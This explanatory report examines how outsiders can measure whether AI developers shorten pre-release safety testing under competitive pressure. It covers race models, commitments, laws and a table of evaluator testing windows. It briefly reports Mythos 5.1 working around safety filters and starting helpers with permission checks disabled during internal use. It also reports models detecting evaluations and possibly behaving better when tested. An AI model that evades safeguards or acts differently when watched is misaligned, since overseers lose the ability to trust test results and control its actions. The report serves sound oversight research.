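# Measuring race-driven safety corner-cutting at AI developers

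## What corner-cutting means and what an outsider can see

Companies that train the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and publish some of the results. Critics say competition makes these companies shorten or skip this work. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", according to Kavukcuoglu (2025) in *Gemini 2.5*. Three weeks later, Google published a six-page document describing the model's safety tests, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

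The three-week gap alone shows little. Google may have released the model before it finished testing. It may also have finished in time and been late only with the paperwork. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) roughly this, saying that the tests took place before release and the document was "forthcoming". Even if the tests were incomplete, the gap would not show whether competition contributed.

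### Shortfall and cause

Corner-cutting means doing less safety work on a model than a stated standard calls for. The standard is a promise the company made, a law, or the company's own earlier practice. The definition doesn't depend on motive or harm, so a company can cut corners through bad planning, or on a model that turns out to be harmless.

Corner-cutting is race-driven when the developer would have done more safety work if no rival had been close. Anyone who accuses a company of it must therefore prove both that its safety work fell short of some standard and that competition was the reason.

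Suppose a company has promised outside testers ten business days with each new model but gives them four. If its managers think outside testing is a waste of time and would have allowed four days even without competitors, competition did not cause the shortfall. Now suppose another company hears of a rival's coming launch and moves its own forward by three weeks, but doubles its testing staff, runs the tests in parallel and keeps every promise it made. Competition changed what this company did without leading it to cut corners.

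The two claims also need different evidence. Records can show a shortfall, but identifying its cause requires knowing what the company would have done without a close rival, which nobody can observe. Occasionally a developer discloses part of the answer, as OpenAI did in its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Kahn and Nolan report that in April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and said it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

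### From training to release

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. During training, the developer saves versions of the model called checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls them "snapshots" and also mentions a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Which version a tester had matters because the released model may be a later and more capable checkpoint.

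Outsiders can see almost nothing of this stage, but the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data ends, is a useful exception. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5.1 and dates the card 1 September, so any testing of the finished model before the card came out lasted at most three months.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Anthropic monitors this use and reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, Mythos 5.1 did things like working around safety filters or starting helper programs with permission checks switched off. Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to publish it. Internal use also benefits the company well before launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the models helped the company's engineers with large software migrations during prerelease testing.

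Internal tests overlap with both stages. Their quality depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, because a badly elicited model looks safer than it is. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists automated and human evaluations throughout training, specialist teams who try to provoke bad behaviour, and "assurance evaluations" by staff outside the development team. An internal council then decides whether to release the model.

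Google tests for dangerous abilities at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, rather than running every test on every model. It sets its alarm thresholds low enough that models built before the next round of tests should stay below the danger level. Google can therefore release a new model based partly on its predecessor's results without breaching its own policy. The public sees only the results of internal testing, which do not show when the tests ran or how many people worked on them.

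External evaluators are organizations outside the developer that test its models, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The testing window is the time they have before release, counted in business days unless stated otherwise. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports windows ranging from zero to more than 20 business days. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators often can only send the model questions and read its answers, without seeing its inner workings.

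Longer testing windows let evaluators design tests for the particular model and repeat them. They also take up the developer's staff time and, as Charnock and colleagues note, can interfere with release schedules, so safety work conflicts quite directly with speed here. An evaluator may publish its own account of the testing, which an observer can compare with the developer's.

The developer then publishes a system card, a document about the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards (Google and some others call it a model card). The card is the main public evidence of everything before it. Its publication date is also evidence, but a later update can erase it. The list in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, for example, has a single column for the "published or updated" date.

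Developers often launch models in stages. Google labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" and later "preview" while the public was already using it. Anthropic splits its strongest models by audience. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a public version with safeguards and a less restricted one for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said that, to release the model "both safely and quickly", it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless requests. It gained some of its speed by making the product more annoying to use, so a faster release doesn't have to be a less safe one. Launch dates are public to the day, but when there are several stages, an observer has to decide which one counts as the release.

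Developers could publish more than they do, but Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It proposes using embedded evaluators, who are external but work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. A team from METR has begun such work at Anthropic. OpenAI has announced its own pilot, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access the company's chief executive had promised.

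### Why a race should lower safety

The general worry, now a standard one, is that race dynamics create pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing, as Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains the reasoning with a short mathematical model.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so adding safety slows a team by an equal amount. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where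 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anybody's capability, its own included. If one team shaves a sliver ε off its safety, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning, compared with losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* × *e*. On the other side of the ledger, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs ε more risk of disaster. Gain and cost balance at

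*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety, if that formula gives more than 1. At this level no team gains by changing course alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The number of teams matters because a team in a crowded field would probably have lost anyway. It gives up little by taking risks, and all the others reason the same way.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. With *e* = 1 and µ = 2 (bitter rivals, and a skill gap that can be up to twice what a team gains by dropping all precautions), their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

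| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge never makes things safer in this table, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The last row follows from the runner-up's choice between overtaking and staying behind. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up must go Δ below the leader's safety level, *s*, for an expected value of *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is better for the runner-up whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't be any safer than that without giving it a reason to overtake. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 over a bitter rival (*e* = 1) settles at a safety level of 0.3. With an advantage of 1, it can take every precaution.

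This is the paper's most useful result for someone watching real companies, because it predicts that the leader does less safety work as the runner-up closes in. It also fits the present better than it fitted 2013, when Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were effectively ignorant even of their own capabilities. Developers now publish their benchmark scores next to their rivals', as Kavukcuoglu did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

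The effect of the number of teams is less consistent than the table suggests. When teams know only their own capability, and skill counts for much more than risk-taking, adding teams lowers the danger. At µ = 10, the formulas give 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks with safety in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. In a later model, *To regulate or not* (2019), adding teams raises the danger because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that always skips safety, and that team wins the race.

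All of this rests on strong assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues set every firm's payoff after a disaster to 0, as if the disaster hit all of them equally. A firm that could survive its rival's disaster would have less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to cut corners on safety. The model also leaves out regulators and customers who pay for reliability.

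A newer model suggests that racing may make AI development less safe even if companies don't reduce their safety effort. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. In a scenario Gan presents as illustrative, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. Each company's safety share stays fixed throughout, but racing leaves less time to build up safety knowledge before reaching each new level of capability. An observer who looked only at budgets would miss this loss.

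There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports that players in a laboratory game took the unsafe option more often after an opponent had done so, but this finding came from exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses failed.

### Five signals and two reasons for caution

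Five kinds of public evidence bear on whether a company is cutting corners. The length of testing before release indicates how good a chance evaluators had of finding dangerous abilities. The timing of safety documents shows whether the public could read about a model's risks by the time it could use the model. Departures of safety staff can point to internal problems that no document mentions, particularly when the people leaving give their reasons. The share of money, staff or computing power that goes to safety indicates how a company ranks safety against its other work. Launch dates set around rivals' launches are the only evidence of the five kinds that bears directly on competition.

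Each signal has confounders, meaning that something other than corner-cutting, or other than competition, could produce it. A four-day testing window is less worrying if the evaluator had already spent a month with an earlier checkpoint. Safety researchers leave for better offers, as other employees do. Two companies may launch in the same week because both were aiming for the same conference.

The other reason for caution is the base rate, or how often a signal appears when nothing is wrong. Suppose system cards come late in 80% of launches where the developer cut its testing short and in 40% of launches where it did not. A late card then doubles the odds that testing was cut short. An observer who first put those odds at one to four should now put them at one to two, which means the developer still probably did not cut testing short. To learn the real percentages, the observer has to record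 the launches that went well along with the ones that made the news.

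## Choosing a yardstick and building a dated record

An observer can measure a shortfall in safety work against the developer's promises, the law, the developer's own past practice or a standard from outside experts. The choice of yardstick often determines whether the observer finds a shortfall. For example, a company that gives an evaluator twelve business days with a new model may have kept its promises, obeyed the law and improved on its past practice, but still missed an expert standard.

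### Voluntary promises

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first large set of promises to the White House on 21 July 2023, according to Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*. Eight more, including Nvidia and Cohere, followed on 12 September. All fifteen promised internal and external testing before releasing a product, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations.

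The companies set no minimum testing time and no deadline for the reports. A company that gave one outside tester one afternoon could argue that it had kept its word. The companies also meant the promises to last only until regulation covered substantially the same ground, so a company could now argue that the laws in Europe and California have replaced them.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. They promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

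An outsider can check that last promise only if the company has stated how much risk is too much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining an acceptable level of risk. Many wrote thresholds in words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Companies also often avoided committing to major steps, writing that they "may consider" pausing development.

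The newest promises date from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord at the White House. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate the resulting reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the steps repeat what the companies already did or had promised.

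The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of these steps sets a minimum testing time or requires a company to publish a system card, so the accord cannot be used to judge any model released so far.

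The US government also reviews some models itself before release, under terms that are not public. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order on 2 June set up voluntary vetting for national security risks, lasting up to a month before public release, according to Newsday (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) puts the limit at 30 days before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners". An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

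The limit of 30 calendar days, about 21 business days, is a maximum, so a one-day review would also comply. In August the administration had no plans to publish the framework for these reviews, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). By September a group of organisations was asking for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

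### Laws

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. A developer can show that it complies by signing the more detailed Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories to its safety chapter must assess their most capable models and report to the Commission's AI Office before putting them on the market, though the public may see only a summary.

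The Code is the only one of these legal instruments with a number for testing time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, quotes Appendix 3.4 as stating that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Charnock and colleagues at one point call this a requirement, but the wording is softer, and a signatory that allowed ten days could answer that its model or method was an exception. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out, so it never accepted the number.

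The Code also calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest that access should increase with the size of the change in the model. For a minor update, sending the model questions and reading its answers may be enough. For a large jump in ability, evaluators should have some access to the model's internal workings, and for a step change, full access along with detailed information about training and safeguards. A developer could therefore give an evaluator 20 days and still fall short if the evaluator could only chat with a far more capable model.

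California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. By the day they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part, but SB 53 sets no minimum testing time.

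In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The state has in effect turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company still writes the promise, and a vaguer framework gives it less to violate.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no model release in 2026 can violate it.

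Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year and publish a transparency report before deploying a new or modified model. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* also describes new California laws that create standards and a state register for AI auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license them. None of these measures specifies how long testing must last, so an observer can use American law to show that a report came out late, but rarely that testing was too short.

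### Expert standards

AEF-1, a voluntary 2025 standard for external evaluations, sets "minimum operating conditions" such as sufficient technical access for the tests. It describes 20 business days, the same figure as in the EU Code, as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems".

A figure of about this size makes sense because, according to Charnock and colleagues, three weeks or less is usually too short to design and repeat tests. This reasoning depends on the number of evaluators staying the same, since a larger team might do as much in less time. A long window can delay the launch and also make the results less accurate, because the model can change so much in four weeks that evaluators test something quite different from what the public gets.

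An expert standard can also be so demanding that it stops distinguishing between companies. Stelling and colleagues graded AI companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere's came last at 8%. Even a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score only 54%. These scores show that the whole industry is far from meeting the standards of older industries. They are little help in judging whether one company did less than usual on one model, particularly as they are based on what companies wrote down rather than what they did.

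### Past practice

A developer's earlier releases can serve as a yardstick even if the company never promised anything and no law applies. They also suit the question of racing, because cutting corners as rivals close in should show up as less testing than the company used to do.

Comparing a developer with its own past practice penalizes developers that once did well. Suppose one developer gave evaluators 25 business days last year and 18 this year, while another gave them five both years. Only the first has fallen short of its past practice, although its evaluators had more than three times as long this year as the other's. A developer that expects this comparison has a reason never to do unusually well, or never to publish its numbers.

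An observer should compare releases of similar importance, since a small update needs less testing than a new generation of models. The median of the last three or four comparable releases is a fairer baseline than the best of them.

Safety frameworks need similar care because companies can rewrite them. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened commitments or made them less specific, often without a change log or a reason. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together while each company stays within its own policy. An observer should therefore check a release against both the framework in force on launch day and the version from six months earlier. If the model passes the new version but fails the old one, the record should show both results.

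### Which yardstick to use

For testing time, the most useful pair of yardsticks is 20 business days and the developer's own median. The fixed number allows comparison between companies, and the median shows change within one. For publication, California's deadline is the clearest, since a report is either online on launch day or it isn't. A company's specific promises are also worth using, and breaking one is stronger evidence than missing an expert standard, because the company itself thought the work worth doing.

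The observer should choose a yardstick before looking at the dates. Someone who chooses afterwards can condemn almost any release, for example by holding one company to the 20 days and another to its own best year. A list of yardsticks with their start dates also helps observers avoid judging a 2025 model by a 2026 law.

| Yardstick | Applies from | Testing before release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
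| White House commitments | July 2023 | Internal and external, no minimum time | Report on each significant model, no deadline |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Risk assessment, no minimum time | Safety framework by February 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | At least 20 business days "appropriate" for most evaluations | Report to the AI Office before release; the public may get a summary |
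| AEF-1 | 2025 | At least 20 business days "often necessary" for novel systems | Not a rule for system cards |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No minimum time | Framework, and a report by the day of deployment |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No minimum time | Much as in California |
| White House accord | 31 December 2026 (first deadlines) | No minimum time | No system card required |

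### One row per release

The record can be a spreadsheet with one row for each release. A preview and the later general launch of the same model share a row. A variant with different safeguards or a different audience gets its own row, as does a new version that the developer ships under an old name. Otherwise, tests of one model would count as tests of another.

Each row needs these entries:

- The model and variant, with the checkpoint that evaluators tested if anyone has named it.
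- First access of any kind, meaning the first day that anybody outside the company, other than an evaluator, could use the model. Previews and programmes for selected customers count.
- General availability, when the ordinary public or any paying customer could use it.
- For each evaluator, the day access began, the day it ended, and the day the evaluator delivered results.
- The date of the system card and of every revision.
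- The nearest launch by a rival, before or after, with its date.
- A source and a level of confidence for each date.

Each date should have its own source and confidence level, because the launch date in a row may be certain while the evaluator's dates are guesswork. Three levels are enough. Confidence is high if the observer has read a dated document from the organisation that took the action, medium if the date comes from a reliable secondary account, and low if the observer worked it out from other facts.

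The record needs separate columns for when an evaluator gets access to a model and when it tests the model, because testing may not start right away. A company may hand over a model seven days before launch to a team that is busy for the first four. miclchen records that Apollo Research received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch, but Apollo indicated that it had less time than that to test it.

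Web pages change, so the observer should save the launch post, the system card and the safety framework on release day, as files and in a public archive such as the Wayback Machine. Saving them again a week and a month later catches most unannounced revisions. An archived copy shows that a document existed by a certain day, but not when it first appeared. If the last archived copy without the system card dates from 3 April and the first copy with it from 9 April, the entry should read "between 3 and 9 April". The record should use one time zone for launches, since an afternoon release in San Francisco falls on the next day in Beijing.

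Sources will conflict, often only because they use different units. OpenAI's o3 system card listed METR's testing time as 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. Both are right if OpenAI was counting business days. When the figures do conflict, the row should keep both, and the evaluator's own account should normally take precedence on how long the evaluator worked.

Two sources that agree may also have the same origin. miclchen credits "Stein et al." with a sentence about how little time evaluators had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That sentence appears word for word in the paper by Charnock and colleagues, who took the information from Anthropic's system card. An observer who treated all three as independent sources would count one fact three times.

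### When a date is missing

Many developers say that outsiders tested a model but not for how long. The record should list the duration as "not disclosed", not as zero. Zero should appear only when the developer or the evaluator has stated that no external testing took place before release. An empty cell should mean that nobody has looked yet.

Suppose a record holds ten releases. Developers disclosed testing windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 business days for four of them and nothing for the other six. An observer wants to know what share were tested for at least 20 business days. Counting the undisclosed windows as zero gives one in ten. Leaving them out gives one in four, which assumes that companies that don't disclose their testing windows test for as long as those that do. The data support only a range, from one in ten if all six fell short to seven in ten if none did. The range is wide because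 most of the windows are undisclosed.

Recording undisclosed testing times as zeros would also reward the wrong companies. A developer that stopped publishing a respectable 15-day testing window would appear to have abandoned testing, while one that had hidden a three-day window for years would appear to improve when it disclosed it. Failing to disclose can still count as a shortfall if the yardstick measures publication. A large developer whose transparency report omits the role of outside evaluators may be in breach of SB 53, regardless of how much time the evaluators had.

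### An example

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after METR and other groups had tested it. A row for it looks like this, turned on its side to fit the page:

| Field | Entry | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and variant | GPT-5 | OpenAI's launch announcement | High |
| First access of any kind | Not disclosed; 7 August 2025 at the latest | OpenAI's launch announcement | Low |
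| General availability | 7 August 2025 | OpenAI's launch announcement | High |
| METR | First checkpoint 10 July; preliminary results 1 August; end of access not disclosed | METR's report, second-hand | Medium |
| Microsoft's red team | "Several weeks"; dates not disclosed | OpenAI's system card, second-hand | Medium |
| Prompt-injection testers | Two weeks; dates not disclosed | OpenAI's system card, second-hand | Medium |
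| System card | 7 August 2025; revisions blank until someone compares archived copies | OpenAI's system card | High |
| Nearest rival launch | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | Anthropic's launch announcement | High |

The evaluators' dates come from miclchen, who compiled them with the help of an AI model, checked only some of them, and advises readers to consult the originals. The dates therefore rate no better than medium. Microsoft's team was not an independent tester, because Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI.

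GPT-5 easily meets the 2023 White House promise on external testing, and SB 53 was not yet in force. The EU Code's figure of 20 business days, which it calls appropriate for "most" cases, is harder to apply. METR had 20 business days between first access and the eve of the launch, 17 up to the preliminary results, and about 15 by its own description of three weeks. The Code is concerned with the time evaluators have to do the work, so the shorter counts are closer to its meaning, and GPT-5 probably fell a little short. When GPT-5 launched, the AI Act's duties had been in force for five days, and fines were still a year away.

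GPT-5 did well by the standard of OpenAI's past practice, with the longest documented access miclchen found among recent models. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later took two weeks, which looks worse because it followed GPT-5.

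## Length of testing before release

Developers and evaluators report testing windows in days, working days, weeks or pairs of dates, so comparing them requires converting them to one unit. Business days work best because the EU Code and the AEF-1 standard both use a figure of 20 business days. Dividing a window's length in business days by 20 shows what share of that figure the evaluator got.

### From dates to a ratio

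For each evaluator, the observer counts the business days from the first day the evaluator could use the model to the last day it ran tests, including both. Weekends and public holidays don't count.

Evaluators rarely publish their last test day. If they state how long they worked, the observer can use that figure, counting each week as five business days. Otherwise, the day the evaluator delivered its first results can stand in for the last test day. If neither is available, the launch date gives a maximum length of testing, since the evaluator may have stopped days earlier.

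The ratio should be calculated separately for each evaluator. Three evaluators with five days each had 15 days in total, but none of them could run a test that takes longer than five days.

METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or 15 business days, which is 75% of the 20-business-day yardstick. Counting the 17 business days up to METR's preliminary results instead would give 85%, so even in this well-documented case the figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

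OpenAI (2025) reported in the GPT-4.5 system card that METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days. Seven consecutive days include five business days, which gives 25%. METR adds that its access began a week before the release. The testing must therefore have run almost up to the launch, leaving OpenAI little time to act on anything METR found.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a summary by AISI, which tested an early snapshot for three working days, or 15% of the yardstick. AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally. It found no sabotage, but it tried only a limited number of scenarios. It also found that the model was good at spotting tests. Given one real conversation and one simulated one, Opus 4.6 identified the simulation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. A model that recognises a test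 may behave better than usual, and three days leave little time to build more convincing scenarios.

### Testing windows since GPT-4

The table below applies the same method to models released since 2023 and adds two evaluators: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, and SecureBio, which tests them for biological risks. Entries with high confidence come from the developer's system card or the evaluator's own report. Most of the others rely on quotations that miclchen collected from such documents, and the entry for Claude Sonnet 4 comes from Charnock and colleagues. "Not established" means that the evaluator tested the model but the length of its testing window is unclear, not that the developer kept it secret.

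| Model and release | Evaluator | Window as reported | Business days | Share of 20 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch | Not disclosed | – | Medium |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External testers | "A number of weeks" | Not disclosed | – | Medium |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | Programme began about 2.5 months before launch | Not disclosed | – | Medium |
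| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 8 | 40% | Medium |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | 25% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | 25% | High |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work in a single week | 5 | 25% | Medium |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 15 | 75% | Medium |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | External evaluators | 1 week | 5 | 25% | Medium |
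| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | 75% | Medium |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Prompt-injection testers | Two weeks | 10 | 50% | Medium |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch | 5 at most | 25% at most | Medium |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | 50% | High |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | 30% | Medium |
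| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 | 25% | Medium |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | 15% | High |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | 25% | Medium |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 24 January, launch 5 February | 8 at most | 40% at most | High |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | 30% | Medium |
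| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | METR, UK AISI | Not established | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No dates in METR's report | Not disclosed | – | High |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | Not established | – | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | Reportedly no access | – | – | Medium |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Not established | – | – | – |
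| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | UK AISI | Not established | – | – | – |

The ratio in the o3 row depends on whether the 15 days in OpenAI's system card are business days or calendar days. If they are business days, they match METR's three weeks and the ratio is 75%. If they are calendar days, they include only 10 or 11 business days and the ratio is 50% to 55%. This difference of 20 to 25 points is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A gap of that size between two models means little unless both figures come from actual dates.

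Dates can sometimes suggest whether a reported testing period was counted in calendar days or business days. AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025 and continued for eight days. Eight business days would have ended on 24 November, the day of the launch, so these were probably calendar days, six of them business days.

### Whether the windows are shrinking

The early and later figures in the table measure different things, so the apparent drop from months in 2023 to days in 2026 may be misleading. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI disclosed when it started recruiting outsiders or when its red-teaming programme began, and any single tester may have had much less time. The figures from o1 onwards give the time one evaluator had.

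Following one evaluator at one company gives a fairer comparison. METR had five business days with o1-preview, five with GPT-4.5, 15 with o3, 15 with GPT-5 and 10 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its time with OpenAI's models rose and then fell, and the next figure, for GPT-5.6 Sol, is missing. AISI had at most five business days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then six with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. AISI's three figures over five months are too few to show a trend.

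Evaluators' coverage of models also has large gaps. The list of evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* goes from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, although OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in between. For Anthropic, it goes from Claude 3.7 in April 2025 to Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The list includes no Google model. Google's only row in the table is from 2024, so the table contains no evidence about its newer models, including Gemini 4.

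These gaps make it impossible to identify a trend. Sixteen rows give a number of business days, including two that give only a maximum. All are under 20, and half are five or fewer. The undisclosed windows could be shorter or longer than these. A developer has an obvious reason not to disclose a short window, but an evaluator who works with a company for months may not think of its access as a window, and so may not report it.

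### The Financial Times report

Better evidence of a decline comes from people who did the testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company was giving its staff and outside groups days to evaluate its newest models, down from several months. The sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. Some testers had less than a week to evaluate o3, which OpenAI was about to release.

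OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and their account fits with the seven days METR had to test GPT-4.5 two months earlier. But readers can't tell which tests the sources had in mind, or whether anyone at OpenAI with a fuller view would have agreed. METR had three weeks with o3, so not every evaluator was in the same position. Both accounts can be true, since a developer can give one group three weeks and another less than one. Someone who knew only how long METR had would have thought o3 was better tested than its other testers did.

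In its reply, OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter. It disagreed with its critics about whether shorter testing was worse, which can't be determined from the number of days spent testing.

### What days leave out

Apollo Research may have had more time with Claude Opus 4.6 than AISI did, but it gave no formal assessment. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, which left at most eight business days before the model launched on 5 February. Apollo's preliminary tests found no gross misbehaviour, but the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being evaluated. Apollo decided that it would learn little without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time. In a statement printed in Anthropic's system card, Apollo said that its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

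The time an evaluator needs depends on the model. If a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the evaluator can reuse last year's experiments. If it behaves differently when it suspects a test, the evaluator may have to design new ones, and even 20 days could be too few. No one can know whether Apollo would have reached a conclusion with a month. Anthropic said it wanted to work with Apollo again and disclosed the outcome, which a company trying to hide a weak test would be unlikely to do, but it still released the model without the assessment.

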